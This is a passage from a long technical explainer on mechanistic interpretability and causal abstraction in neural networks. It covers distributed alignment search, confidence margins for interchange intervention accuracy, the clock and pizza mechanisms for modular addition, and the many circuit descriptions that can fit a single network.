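Here we knew the angle. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. Let h_b and h_s be the activations of a layer on the base and the source, and let Q be a rotation matrix with one row and one column for each neuron. D is a matrix that keeps the coordinates assigned to the chosen variable and sets the rest to 0, and I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The new activations are

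h = Qᵀ[(I − D)Q h_b + D Q h_s],

where Qᵀ rotates back. We feed h into the rest of the network and compare the output with the algorithm's prediction for the same swap. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, then adjusts Q to bring the two closer together. The network's own weights stay as they were. Because each coordinate is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer, two variables can share the same neurons.

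*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS and applied it to the paired circuit's task, known as hierarchical equality. The network had learned the task from examples, and Geiger and colleagues remark that looking at such a network's weights gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm. DAS found a perfect alignment between the network's representations and the variables for the two comparisons.

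DAS also found a perfect alignment in a second experiment, where the variable was whether one word entails another. But the researchers could split the part of the activations that DAS had found into smaller parts that represented the identity of each word. So a perfect swap of the variable did not mean that the network stored only the entailment relation, just as a perfect swap of B1 in the sum-valued circuit doesn't mean that B1 stores only whether the inputs match. For hierarchical equality, they could not split the comparisons into representations of the objects compared, which they call a foundational result. This is good evidence that the network computed the comparisons and carried only their results forward.

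### Current practice

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the general strategy as "what-then-where", in which researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The paper takes a perfect IIA for every variable to mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network. This is too strong if "all possible" includes activations that no input produces. The hand-built network has a perfect IIA, but it gives the wrong answer when H1 and H2 are both set to 1.

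DAS does not determine how many coordinates each variable needs. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each candidate number of coordinates and keeps the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studied the language model Alpaca, avoids this search by learning the number of coordinates along with the rotation. Each coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of its value comes from the source. The computation required then depends only on the number of variables in the algorithm, whereas with ordinary DAS it also grows with the number of neurons.

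The 2025 study of number variables scores the trained rotation on interventions held out from training. This precaution is important because a rotation of 512 neurons has 130,816 adjustable numbers and could fit its training examples without generalising to new ones.

A rotation works only if the variables lie along straight directions in the space of activations. Geiger and colleagues worry that this assumption is too restrictive and want the theory to allow any invertible recoding. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) already describes DAS more broadly, as learning an invertible function that separates the algorithm's variables from each other and from activity that does not affect behaviour. A further problem is how much IIA means when that function can be non-linear.

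Other methods find directions without starting from an algorithm. Sparse autoencoders, for example, learn to rewrite activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers must then work out which features, if any, correspond to a variable. Because sparse autoencoders never reconstruct activations perfectly, Geiger and colleagues count them only as approximate translations. They also cite a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues that uses interchange interventions to compare methods of finding features.

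### How reliable is an IIA score?

For most networks there are too many pairs of inputs to test them all, so a published IIA is an estimate from a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, objects that researchers often run a few thousand interventions and report a single number with no margin of error. If they fix the number of tests n in advance and draw each test independently, a standard result says that with 95 per cent confidence the true IIA is within

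√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the estimate. With 1,000 tests this is about 4 percentage points, and it takes about 18,400 tests to bring it down to 1 point. A million pairs made from 1,000 examples, as in the 2021 study, don't count as a million independent tests, because each example appears in so many of them.

The formula no longer applies if researchers check the results as they come in and stop when they like them. Asiaee gives margins that stay valid however often researchers check. The simplest version is much less precise, with a margin of 4.6 points after 5,000 tests, compared with 1.9 for a fixed sample. A more elaborate version takes into account how much the results vary, and needs far fewer tests when nearly all of them succeed.

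Asiaee tried these methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits and has 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. Instead of an algorithm, Asiaee used a version of the network that kept only some of those neurons as the simpler model. Each test used two images, replaced the values of randomly chosen retained neurons in one run with their values from the other, and checked whether the full and reduced networks still gave the same answer.

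In the best case, the reduced network kept the 256 neurons whose activity varied most. When each of these had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the estimated IIA was 99.0 per cent. The elaborate method needed 64 tests to establish that the true value was at least 90 per cent, while the simple one needed 1,141. When the chance of a swap was 50 per cent, the estimate fell to 68.9 per cent.

Both figures are correct, but one comes from changing roughly 26 neurons at a time and the other from changing roughly 128. An IIA therefore means little unless we know which interventions it averages over, and Asiaee recommends reporting it for several kinds of intervention. The result can also depend on how we compare outputs. In a further experiment with heavy swaps, counting identical answers gave 67.4 per cent, while comparing the networks' full output probabilities gave 57.8 per cent. With milder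 swaps, the two measures were indistinguishable.

More tests make the estimate more precise, but they can't show that we have proposed the right algorithm. Asiaee says the method addresses only estimation and leaves open whether the chosen abstraction captures the causal structure of interest. Even if IIA is 99 per cent with a narrow margin of error, another algorithm, under another alignment, could score just as well.

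## Trained networks that behave alike but work differently

In most of the examples so far, somebody designed two circuits to compute the same function. Training can also produce networks that give the same answers by different means, although it can be hard to say how different the means are.

### Two ways to add around a clock

The best-known case is modular addition, which is ordinary addition that starts again from zero at some number p. On a clock p is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers a and b in this way with p = 59. The two networks they compared in detail gave the correct answer for all 59² = 3,481 possible inputs.

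One network was a standard transformer, in which a component called attention gives the two inputs weights that depend on the inputs themselves. In the other network, those weights were constant. Both learned to represent each number t as a point on a circle, [cos wt, sin wt], where w is 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that fixes the order of the numbers around the circle. But they seemed to combine the two points differently.

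In the procedure that Zhong and colleagues call Clock, which other researchers had already found in such networks, the network adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates, since

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

and similarly for the sine. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest for the correct answer.

The Pizza procedure avoids multiplying a's coordinates by b's. It takes the midpoint between the two points, which is

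cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)].

The line from the centre through the midpoint depends only on the sum, and the distance from the centre depends only on the difference. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, while the "midpoint" of 8 and 8 is 8 itself, in exactly the opposite direction. Both pairs add up to 4, so the network has to treat opposite directions alike. It can do so with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score becomes approximately

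|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is a weakness because it is close to 0 when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On the twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the answers right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent, while the Clock network still got every answer right.

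Two measurements distinguish the procedures. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in a's point and in b's point. In Pizza only the sum of the points matters, so the two responses are the same, whereas in Clock the response to one point depends on where the other is. The similarity was 99.37 per cent for the network with constant attention and 33.36 per cent for the standard one. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among inputs with the same difference a − b, as a fraction of its overall variation. It should be low for Pizza, and it was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard one.

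The second measurement uses only the networks' outputs. The two networks compute the same function if we count only the chosen answer as the output, but different functions if we count all 59 scores. So they are a less pure example than the paired and rewired circuits, which give the same output as each other on every input.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually and found a sharp change from Pizza to Clock. But most of their networks fitted neither description, since only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 12 per cent or less of those with two to four layers represented the numbers on circles.

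### Are clock and pizza really different?

Later work has questioned whether these are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined networks of both kinds and found in each an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from 0 to 14, for example, from its remainders when divided by 3 and 5. Since 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but a neuron can still respond to numbers at roughly equal intervals. In the Pizza network, one group of neurons had k = 15, which gives an interval of 59/15, or about 3.9. A neuron in this group that responded strongly to one number also responded strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each group narrows down the possible answers, and the network adds the groups' scores to identify the correct one.

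Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that Clock does not occur naturally in practice. They start from the finding that each neuron in the first layer after attention receives an input of roughly

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, a group of neurons with the same k retains only the sum of a's point and b's point, as in Pizza. If the shifts are independent, the group retains both points separately. Neither case gives the Clock representation. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found that in both kinds of transformer the two shifts were usually close. They also re-examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per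 cent of the variation within a group, which is what adding the two points would produce.

But their own figures still show a difference. On a measure of distance between distributions, where 0 means no difference, the two kinds of transformer are only 0.03 apart in their neurons' shifts but 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity, a gap they label very strong in their table. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that neither of the old measurements separates the two kinds in every case. They also report that in the standard transformers a few neurons respond directly to the sum a + b, because attention does a weak form of multiplication.

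The evidence now suggests that the two kinds of network differ only in degree. Both add the points, and the standard transformer also multiplies a little. Whether we call that one algorithm or two depends on how detailed a causal model we want. A model with one variable for each group of neurons may be true of both, but a model with a variable for the product cos wa cos wb could describe only the standard transformer, and only in part.

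### One image, two sets of neurons

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose entire behaviour can be shown in one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces an image, and we can draw any neuron's activity the same way.

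Kumar and colleagues' main example is a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw fifteen images and chose the parents of the next generation, and an evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and connections of the networks that produced the images. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network in regular layers without altering its computation. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent until it produced an effectively identical image.

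The skull is roughly symmetric. A network can produce this symmetry either by computing a quantity early on that is the same for x and −x and making everything else depend on it, or by computing the two halves separately. In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appear early and persist, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, none of the twelve layers before the output shows any symmetry.

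Kumar and colleagues then varied single weights. This changes a mechanism, whereas a hard intervention holds a variable at a value, but it still shows how the parts work together. In the evolved network, changing one weight altered the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the image in ways that made no sense to a viewer. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets the contrast as a case where two representations can agree under observation but disagree under intervention.

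The neurons may be the wrong variables to look at, and a recoding might reveal the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely because many of the trained network's neurons show fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. They also tried another set of coordinates for the activations and changed weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. This is reasonable evidence against a simple rotation, but it doesn't rule out every recoding. Much of the evidence is also pictures that readers must judge by eye. Kumar and colleagues chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, and have released the full set.

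It is less clear that gradient descent is the cause. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding with AI models instead of people choosing the images. Changing weights in a network that had evolved this way to draw a skull gave fairly smooth variations that mostly still looked like skulls, but no weight neatly controlled the eyes or the mouth. The paper also notes that the evolved networks could change their connections as they grew, while the trained network had a fixed architecture. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions too, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. Kumar and colleagues themselves say that gradient descent need not always lead to fracture.

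They suspect that large language models have the same problem. One of their examples is GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. They conclude that it had separate procedures for adding different kinds of objects. Six trials are not much evidence for that, since a single procedure that was sensitive to irrelevant words could also produce these answers.

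### Adding months as if they were numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model from Meta, which seems to reuse one addition mechanism for several subjects. They asked the model questions such as which month is six months after August. For offsets of up to one full cycle, it was right 82 per cent of the time for months, 92 per cent for weekdays and 97 per cent for hours.

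The model represents months on a circle, which suggests that it adds them by modular arithmetic. But it could also add 6 and 8 in the ordinary way, get 14, and then convert 14 to February. The two procedures give the same answer to every question but have different intermediate variables. The variable has twelve possible values in the first procedure, while in the second it can be any sum from 2 to 36, because the study used offsets of up to 24 months. For example, one month and thirteen months after August are both September, but the second procedure gets there through sums of 9 and 21.

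Feucht and colleagues first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines its inputs. Before a block of neurons in layer 18, swapping the starting month or the offset between two questions changed the answer as predicted more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after the block, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked every time. The same happened with weekdays, hours and plain sums. But at the position where the model was about to answer, they could not reliably find the circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

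They then copied activity from questions about months into a plain addition problem. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 made the model output different numbers, so layer 18 holds more than a position on the circle of months, which would be the same for both sums. Overall, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. Copying activity from 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February, about as reliably as the model normally answers such questions.

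The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer 18 block. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the block's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups that track the remainder when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers suited to base-10 arithmetic, not by 7, 12 or 24.

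The model's mistakes also fit this account. Most occur when the answer passes the end of the cycle, as with two months after December. When the model got a question wrong, copying its activity into an addition problem still produced the correct sum (30 for twenty months after October) in 63 per cent of cases. So it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works, and they caution that other models may use a different mechanism. They compared one network with two possible algorithms, so the study does not show that some other network answers the same questions by modular arithmetic.

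### Comparing networks without knowing their algorithms

The experiments on Llama required a hypothesis about its algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to find out whether two networks share an algorithm without first saying what it is. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every such network, so their method, called Congruity, uses a sample:

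1. For each network, find the parts that do not matter for the task, and change or remove some of them to make variants that should still use the same algorithm.
2. Measure how far apart two networks' internal activations are, by testing how well a linear formula can convert each set into the other.
3. Check whether a network is at least as close to its own variant as it is to the other network.

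If the two networks use the same algorithm, the answer to step 3 should be yes about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the algorithms are clearly different, the answer should almost always be yes, which gives a score of 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and those that look for duplicates.

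Sun and Toneva then turned to trained language models, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one mechanism for this, while models in the Pythia family use another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

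These results agree with the earlier studies, but models in one family also have similar architectures and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The test with hand-written algorithms avoids this problem, though it is weaker evidence about networks that have learned from data. The choice of a linear formula also matters, because no linear formula turns the paired circuit's B1, which is 0 or 1, into the sum A1 + A2, or the sum into B1. Congruity would therefore tend to distinguish the paired circuit from the sum-valued one, although interchange interventions do not when only the output is measured.

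### Why it matters if the answers are the same

We can check every input for modular addition, the skull and the paired circuit, so we can predict the output without knowing the mechanism. Kumar and colleagues argue that the mechanism still matters when we want to change the network. Someone who wants a different skull can adjust the mouth in the evolved network, but almost any change to the trained one spoils the image. Kumar and colleagues also expect fractured networks to be worse at learning new things. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses the same kind of matched networks to study how learning a new task makes a network lose an old skill.

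A language model's mechanism also matters for prediction, because two networks that agree on every tested input may disagree on others. The two pairings, for example, disagree once the inputs can take three values. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which computation a system implements is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

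In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a language model's mechanism helps predict whether it will answer an unfamiliar question correctly. For each of five tasks, they took a causal model from earlier research and used ordinary examples to locate its variables in the network. They then changed the examples in ways that should not affect how one solves the task but that made the language model less accurate.

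One task asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Its causal model checks whether the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one, and outputs yes if both are true. The unfamiliar version gives prices in lira instead of dollars. In the task about John and Mary, the unfamiliar names come from another language. The other tasks include exam questions, and researchers know only part of the mechanism for the more open-ended ones.

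Huang and colleagues proposed two methods. The first, counterfactual simulation, works like an interchange intervention. After the model answers a question about lira, we copy the activity that represents the key variable from that run into several runs on dollar questions that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model now gives the same answer it gave to the lira question, the lira answer probably came from the usual mechanism, and the method predicts that it is correct. If the answer varies with the dollar question, something outside the mechanism probably influenced the lira answer. The second method, value probing, measures how clearly the variable's activity falls on one side or the other of the boundary between its possible values.

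The baselines for these methods were the model's own confidence in its answers and probes trained on activations chosen without knowing their causal role. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. On familiar kinds of questions, the causal methods did about as well as confidence or slightly better. On unfamiliar ones, they did significantly better than both baselines. Counterfactual simulation, the stronger of the two causal methods, improved the average by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods.

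This is good evidence that knowing which internal variables matter is useful in practice, but the method requires a mechanism that someone has already found and a set of questions whose answers are known to be right. A correct intermediate value also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When asked which month is twenty months after October, Llama correctly computed 30 but then named the wrong month.

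### When an abstraction fails on new inputs

A causal model can pass every test on one set of inputs and still describe the network wrongly. For example, a network might have two inputs, X1 and X2, an intermediate variable X3 that copies X1, and an output that copies X3. X2 then has no effect on the output. If the two inputs are always equal in the available data, the only cases are (0,0) and (1,1).

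The proposed algorithm is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and the output Y3 copies Y2. We match Y2 with X3 and the two outputs with each other, but we match Y1 with X2, which is the wrong input.

| Run | X2, X3 and output in the network | Y1, Y2 and Y3 in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1,1) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0,0) with X3 held at 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1,1) with X3 held at 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
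| (1,0), a new input | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The algorithm matches the network in the first four rows, including both interventions on the intermediate variable, even though it implies that X2 determines the output. It fails only when the two inputs differ.

We could avoid the wrong prediction by adding the condition that X1 equals X2. Stating when an explanation applies is sensible for a network that works in typical cases and fails on rare ones, but this explanation would still be wrong about which input the network uses. We could find out which one it uses by copying X1 or X2 alone from the run on (1,1) into the run on (0,0), since only copying X1 changes the output. But this creates the input (1,0) or (0,1), so it amounts to testing on a larger set of inputs.

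Adding a few more inputs does not solve the problem in general, because for any finite set of tests we can imagine a network that follows the algorithm on all of them and does something else on the next input. To generalise from the tests, we have to assume that the network is not like this, which the tests alone cannot establish.

Counterfactual simulation avoids part of the problem because it checks each new input separately, but it would miss the mistake in this example. Suppose the task is to copy X2. The network gets both original inputs right but answers 1 for (1,0), where the correct answer is 0. If we take X3 as the key variable and copy its value from this run into the run on (0,0), the output is again 1. The method would therefore predict that 1 is correct, because it tests only the path from X3 to the output, and the network goes wrong before X3.

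## Several graphs that fit the same network

Many causal models can compute the same function, but interventions can usually distinguish them. A researcher studying a single trained network can intervene on every neuron in it, so we might expect there to be one correct description of how it works, and papers in the field often refer to "the circuit" for a task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, tests this expectation on networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate descriptions.

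### Compatible and conflicting descriptions

Two descriptions of a network can both be right. If a device stores A1 + A2, the sum-valued circuit describes it correctly, and so does the paired circuit, which omits only the difference between a sum of 0 and a sum of 2. Philosophers who defend explanatory pluralism have cases like this in mind, where explanations serve different purposes or omit different details.

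Méloux and colleagues looked for incompatible explanations, meaning those that explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The paired and rewired circuits would be incompatible descriptions of one device, because they differ in which inputs they say it compares.

Disagreement about location is often less serious. If two neurons carry the same value, one researcher can find B1 in the first and another in the second, and both are right unless one claims to have found the only copy. Sun and Toneva allow for this by defining an implementation as a set of subnetworks that share one interpretation.

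### Listing the descriptions of a small network

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Méloux and colleagues trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ.

Some researchers first find a part of the network that does the task, then interpret it. To follow this approach, Méloux's team ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then read each neuron as a logic gate, dividing its activations into a high range (1) and a low range (0) and checking that the gate's output followed from the values of the neurons feeding into it. The subnetworks had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

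The team tested the what-then-where strategy, which starts from an algorithm, on two algorithms for XOR. They searched for neurons where the intermediate gates had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), meaning that the network and the algorithm agreed after every swap. They found such neurons for both algorithms, with 159 ways to map the algorithms onto the network, not counting mappings that another one already covered.

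The count of 45,543 is the weaker evidence, because a reading only has to fit the activations that ordinary inputs produce. For example, the paper lists 24 readings of one subnetwork from another network trained on XOR. In two of them, the last hidden layer has a neuron P that is 0 only when the inputs differ, and a neuron Q that is 0 only when both inputs are 1. The output is NOT P in one reading and Q AND NOT P in the other.

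| Run | P | Q | NOT P | Q AND NOT P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) with Q copied from (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The readings agree on all four inputs, but a single interchange intervention would tell them apart.

Other readings conflict because each gate can have only two values. One neuron in the first hidden layer of the same subnetwork is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. Depending on where we divide this range, the neuron is a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) or a NAND gate (0 only if both are 1). A three-valued variable that holds the number of 1s among the inputs would cover both readings.

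The mappings with perfect IIA are harder to dismiss because they rest on interventions, but they also include duplicates. In this second network, 4 of the 56 XOR formulas the team tried had perfect mappings, 12 in all. One formula is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), and another is NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)). Their gates are in the same neurons and differ only in which state we call 1, so they are one model with different value labels. The same is true of the other two formulas. Removing the duplicates leaves two algorithms and six mappings. The longer algorithm has an extra step, and the shorter one can use either of two neurons for A OR B.

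### What changes the number of descriptions

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks of different sizes, each trained on a logic gate. In networks with two neurons per hidden layer, starting from subnetworks gave a median of 38 readings, and starting from algorithms gave a median of 8 mappings. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. These figures leave out networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading. The numbers of readings are lower bounds because the team had to skip the largest subnetworks.

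Training a network on several gates at once reduced the ambiguity. With three neurons per layer, the number of descriptions that fit the network fell as the team increased the number of gates from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. They had expected networks trained on more gates to use their neurons more efficiently, perhaps with fewer for each gate.

Training to a lower error made little difference, though the number of algorithms fell modestly at the lowest errors. Several descriptions also fitted untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate, so the ambiguity does not depend on how a network learned its task.

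### Do we need a single description?

One response is that an explanation only has to be useful, for instance by letting us predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this seriously and mention a dispute about distributed alignment search, the method that learns where an algorithm's variables are in a network. Critics argued that the method can misrepresent a network's mechanism, and its defenders replied, in part, that the results still support prediction and control.

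All 85 subnetworks predict the XOR network's output equally well, because the team selected them for that. But they can lead to different predictions about what happens if we damage the network. If two paths can each produce the answer, a subnetwork with only one of them suggests that cutting that path would stop the network from computing XOR, although the full network might still use the other. We can therefore use more than one description, but only if they give the same answers to the questions we're asking.

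Different circuits sometimes reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models in the Pythia family. The copying task was to continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers varied only how common the words or word fragments were in the models' training data. The circuits had different connections, but those found on common items also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions kept at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that activity from common and rare items was interchangeable. As a check, the researchers trained small networks to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

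*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that its own set of circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether a difference in structure is harmless.

### Could a stricter standard single one out?

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also ask why we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

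Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for an essential core in GPT-2. They used sentences such as the one in which John gives a drink to Mary, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. A subnetwork with only three connections was right 86.7 per cent of the time. Removing any one of these connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. With the rest of the model unchanged, it therefore needs at least two of the three. But when they split the task into two sentence patterns, they found accurate subnetworks for each pattern that used none of the three connections.

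Demanding full causal abstraction is more promising. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction requires the algorithm to account for all of the network's states, and that leaving out a component needs a causal justification. IIA, as they measure it, tests one variable at a time and compares only the outputs. This stricter test would eliminate some candidates but would not always leave just one.

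Consider a network whose hidden layer copies the four inputs into neurons h1 to h4, and whose output is 1 if an even number of these neurons are 1. Let h1 and h2 together stand for B1 = [h1 = h2], and let h3 and h4 stand for B2 = [h3 = h4]. Whatever zeros and ones we set these neurons to, the output is [B1 = B2], so the paired circuit is an exact abstraction of the network. If we instead group h1 with h3 and h2 with h4, the rewired circuit is also an exact abstraction. Both abstractions use every neuron, although the network compares nothing before its last step.

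An extra check that Geiger and colleagues used for hierarchical equality helps here. They tried to split a comparison into representations of the individual objects. In the copying network this split is easy, because h1 holds A1 and h2 holds A2, and it would show that the hidden layer has not yet made either comparison. The maps in this example are very simple, while the theorem in the next section covers unrestricted maps.

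### Do larger networks have the same problem?

Méloux and colleagues accept that networks with a handful of neurons may be misleading, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why. They also trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last part, with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, was small enough to search, and it contained 3,209 subnetworks that each reproduced its behaviour. Each of these forms a working subnetwork of the full network when combined with the whole earlier part, so the full network has at least 3,209. The test is limited because the part they searched was still tiny and the task was easy.

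The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. Chen and colleagues searched for a subnetwork that could do the task with John and Mary, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two subnetworks they found were always right. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. In another experiment, they ran the search 20 times without the penalty. Together, the resulting subnetworks used 6,560 different connections, but only 20 appeared in all of them.

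Part of this variety arises because the subnetworks only had to choose between two names. When Chen's team used a different search method and required subnetworks to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words, the smallest overlap between any two rose from 6.4 to 34 per cent. As in the tiny networks trained on several gates, having more behaviour to explain left less room for alternatives.

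Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found similar redundancy in groups of just 12 neurons. He asked three language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the 12 neurons' activity from a question about the first step into the two-step question often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, there were two subsets with no neuron in common, each of which was enough by itself to change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. The link with confidence is tentative because Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

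### Conditions that make the description unique

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, ask when we could recover a simpler causal model from measurements alone, without first proposing an algorithm. They assume that the measured variables, such as neurons, influence one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors. They prove that the factors then form a causal abstraction of the measured variables. The arrows into and out of the factors are also unique, apart from how we number the factors, if five conditions hold:

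- the arrows form no loops;
- the measured variables have no unmeasured common causes;
- the variables are statistically independent exactly where the graph implies that they are;
- each factor has at least two parents among the measured variables;
- each factor has an in-anchor, which is a measured variable that affects only that factor, and an out-anchor, which is a measured variable that depends only on that factor.

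The paired circuit shows why anchors matter. Suppose we can measure the inputs and C, and B1 and B2 are the hidden factors. A1 is an in-anchor for B1, but B1 has no out-anchor because C depends on both factors. We can see only that the four inputs affect C, which fits all three pairings. Now suppose we can also measure two out-anchors, a wire that copies B1 and a wire that copies B2. The first wire depends only on A1 and A2, so the rewired circuit no longer fits.

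Even under these conditions, we can recover the factors' values only up to a one-to-one relabelling, such as swapping 0 and 1. Saulus and colleagues show that if each factor is a weighted sum of its parents plus a constant, the relabelling can change only the factor's scale and zero point, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does.

A neural network is unlikely to meet all of these conditions. The independence condition is especially hard for a deterministic network to meet, as the paired circuit with coin-toss inputs showed. Researchers also need to know the number of factors in advance.

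Saulus's team first tested their method on artificial data with known factors. In the settings where the theory allowed a perfect score of 1, the correlation between the true and recovered factors averaged 0.83. They then tried the method on five networks that decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on a measure that also detects non-linear relationships. Unlike a person, the networks may not check divisibility by 3 separately. Saulus's team leave it to future work to test whether changing the factors changes a network's behaviour as predicted.

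### Different models for different inputs

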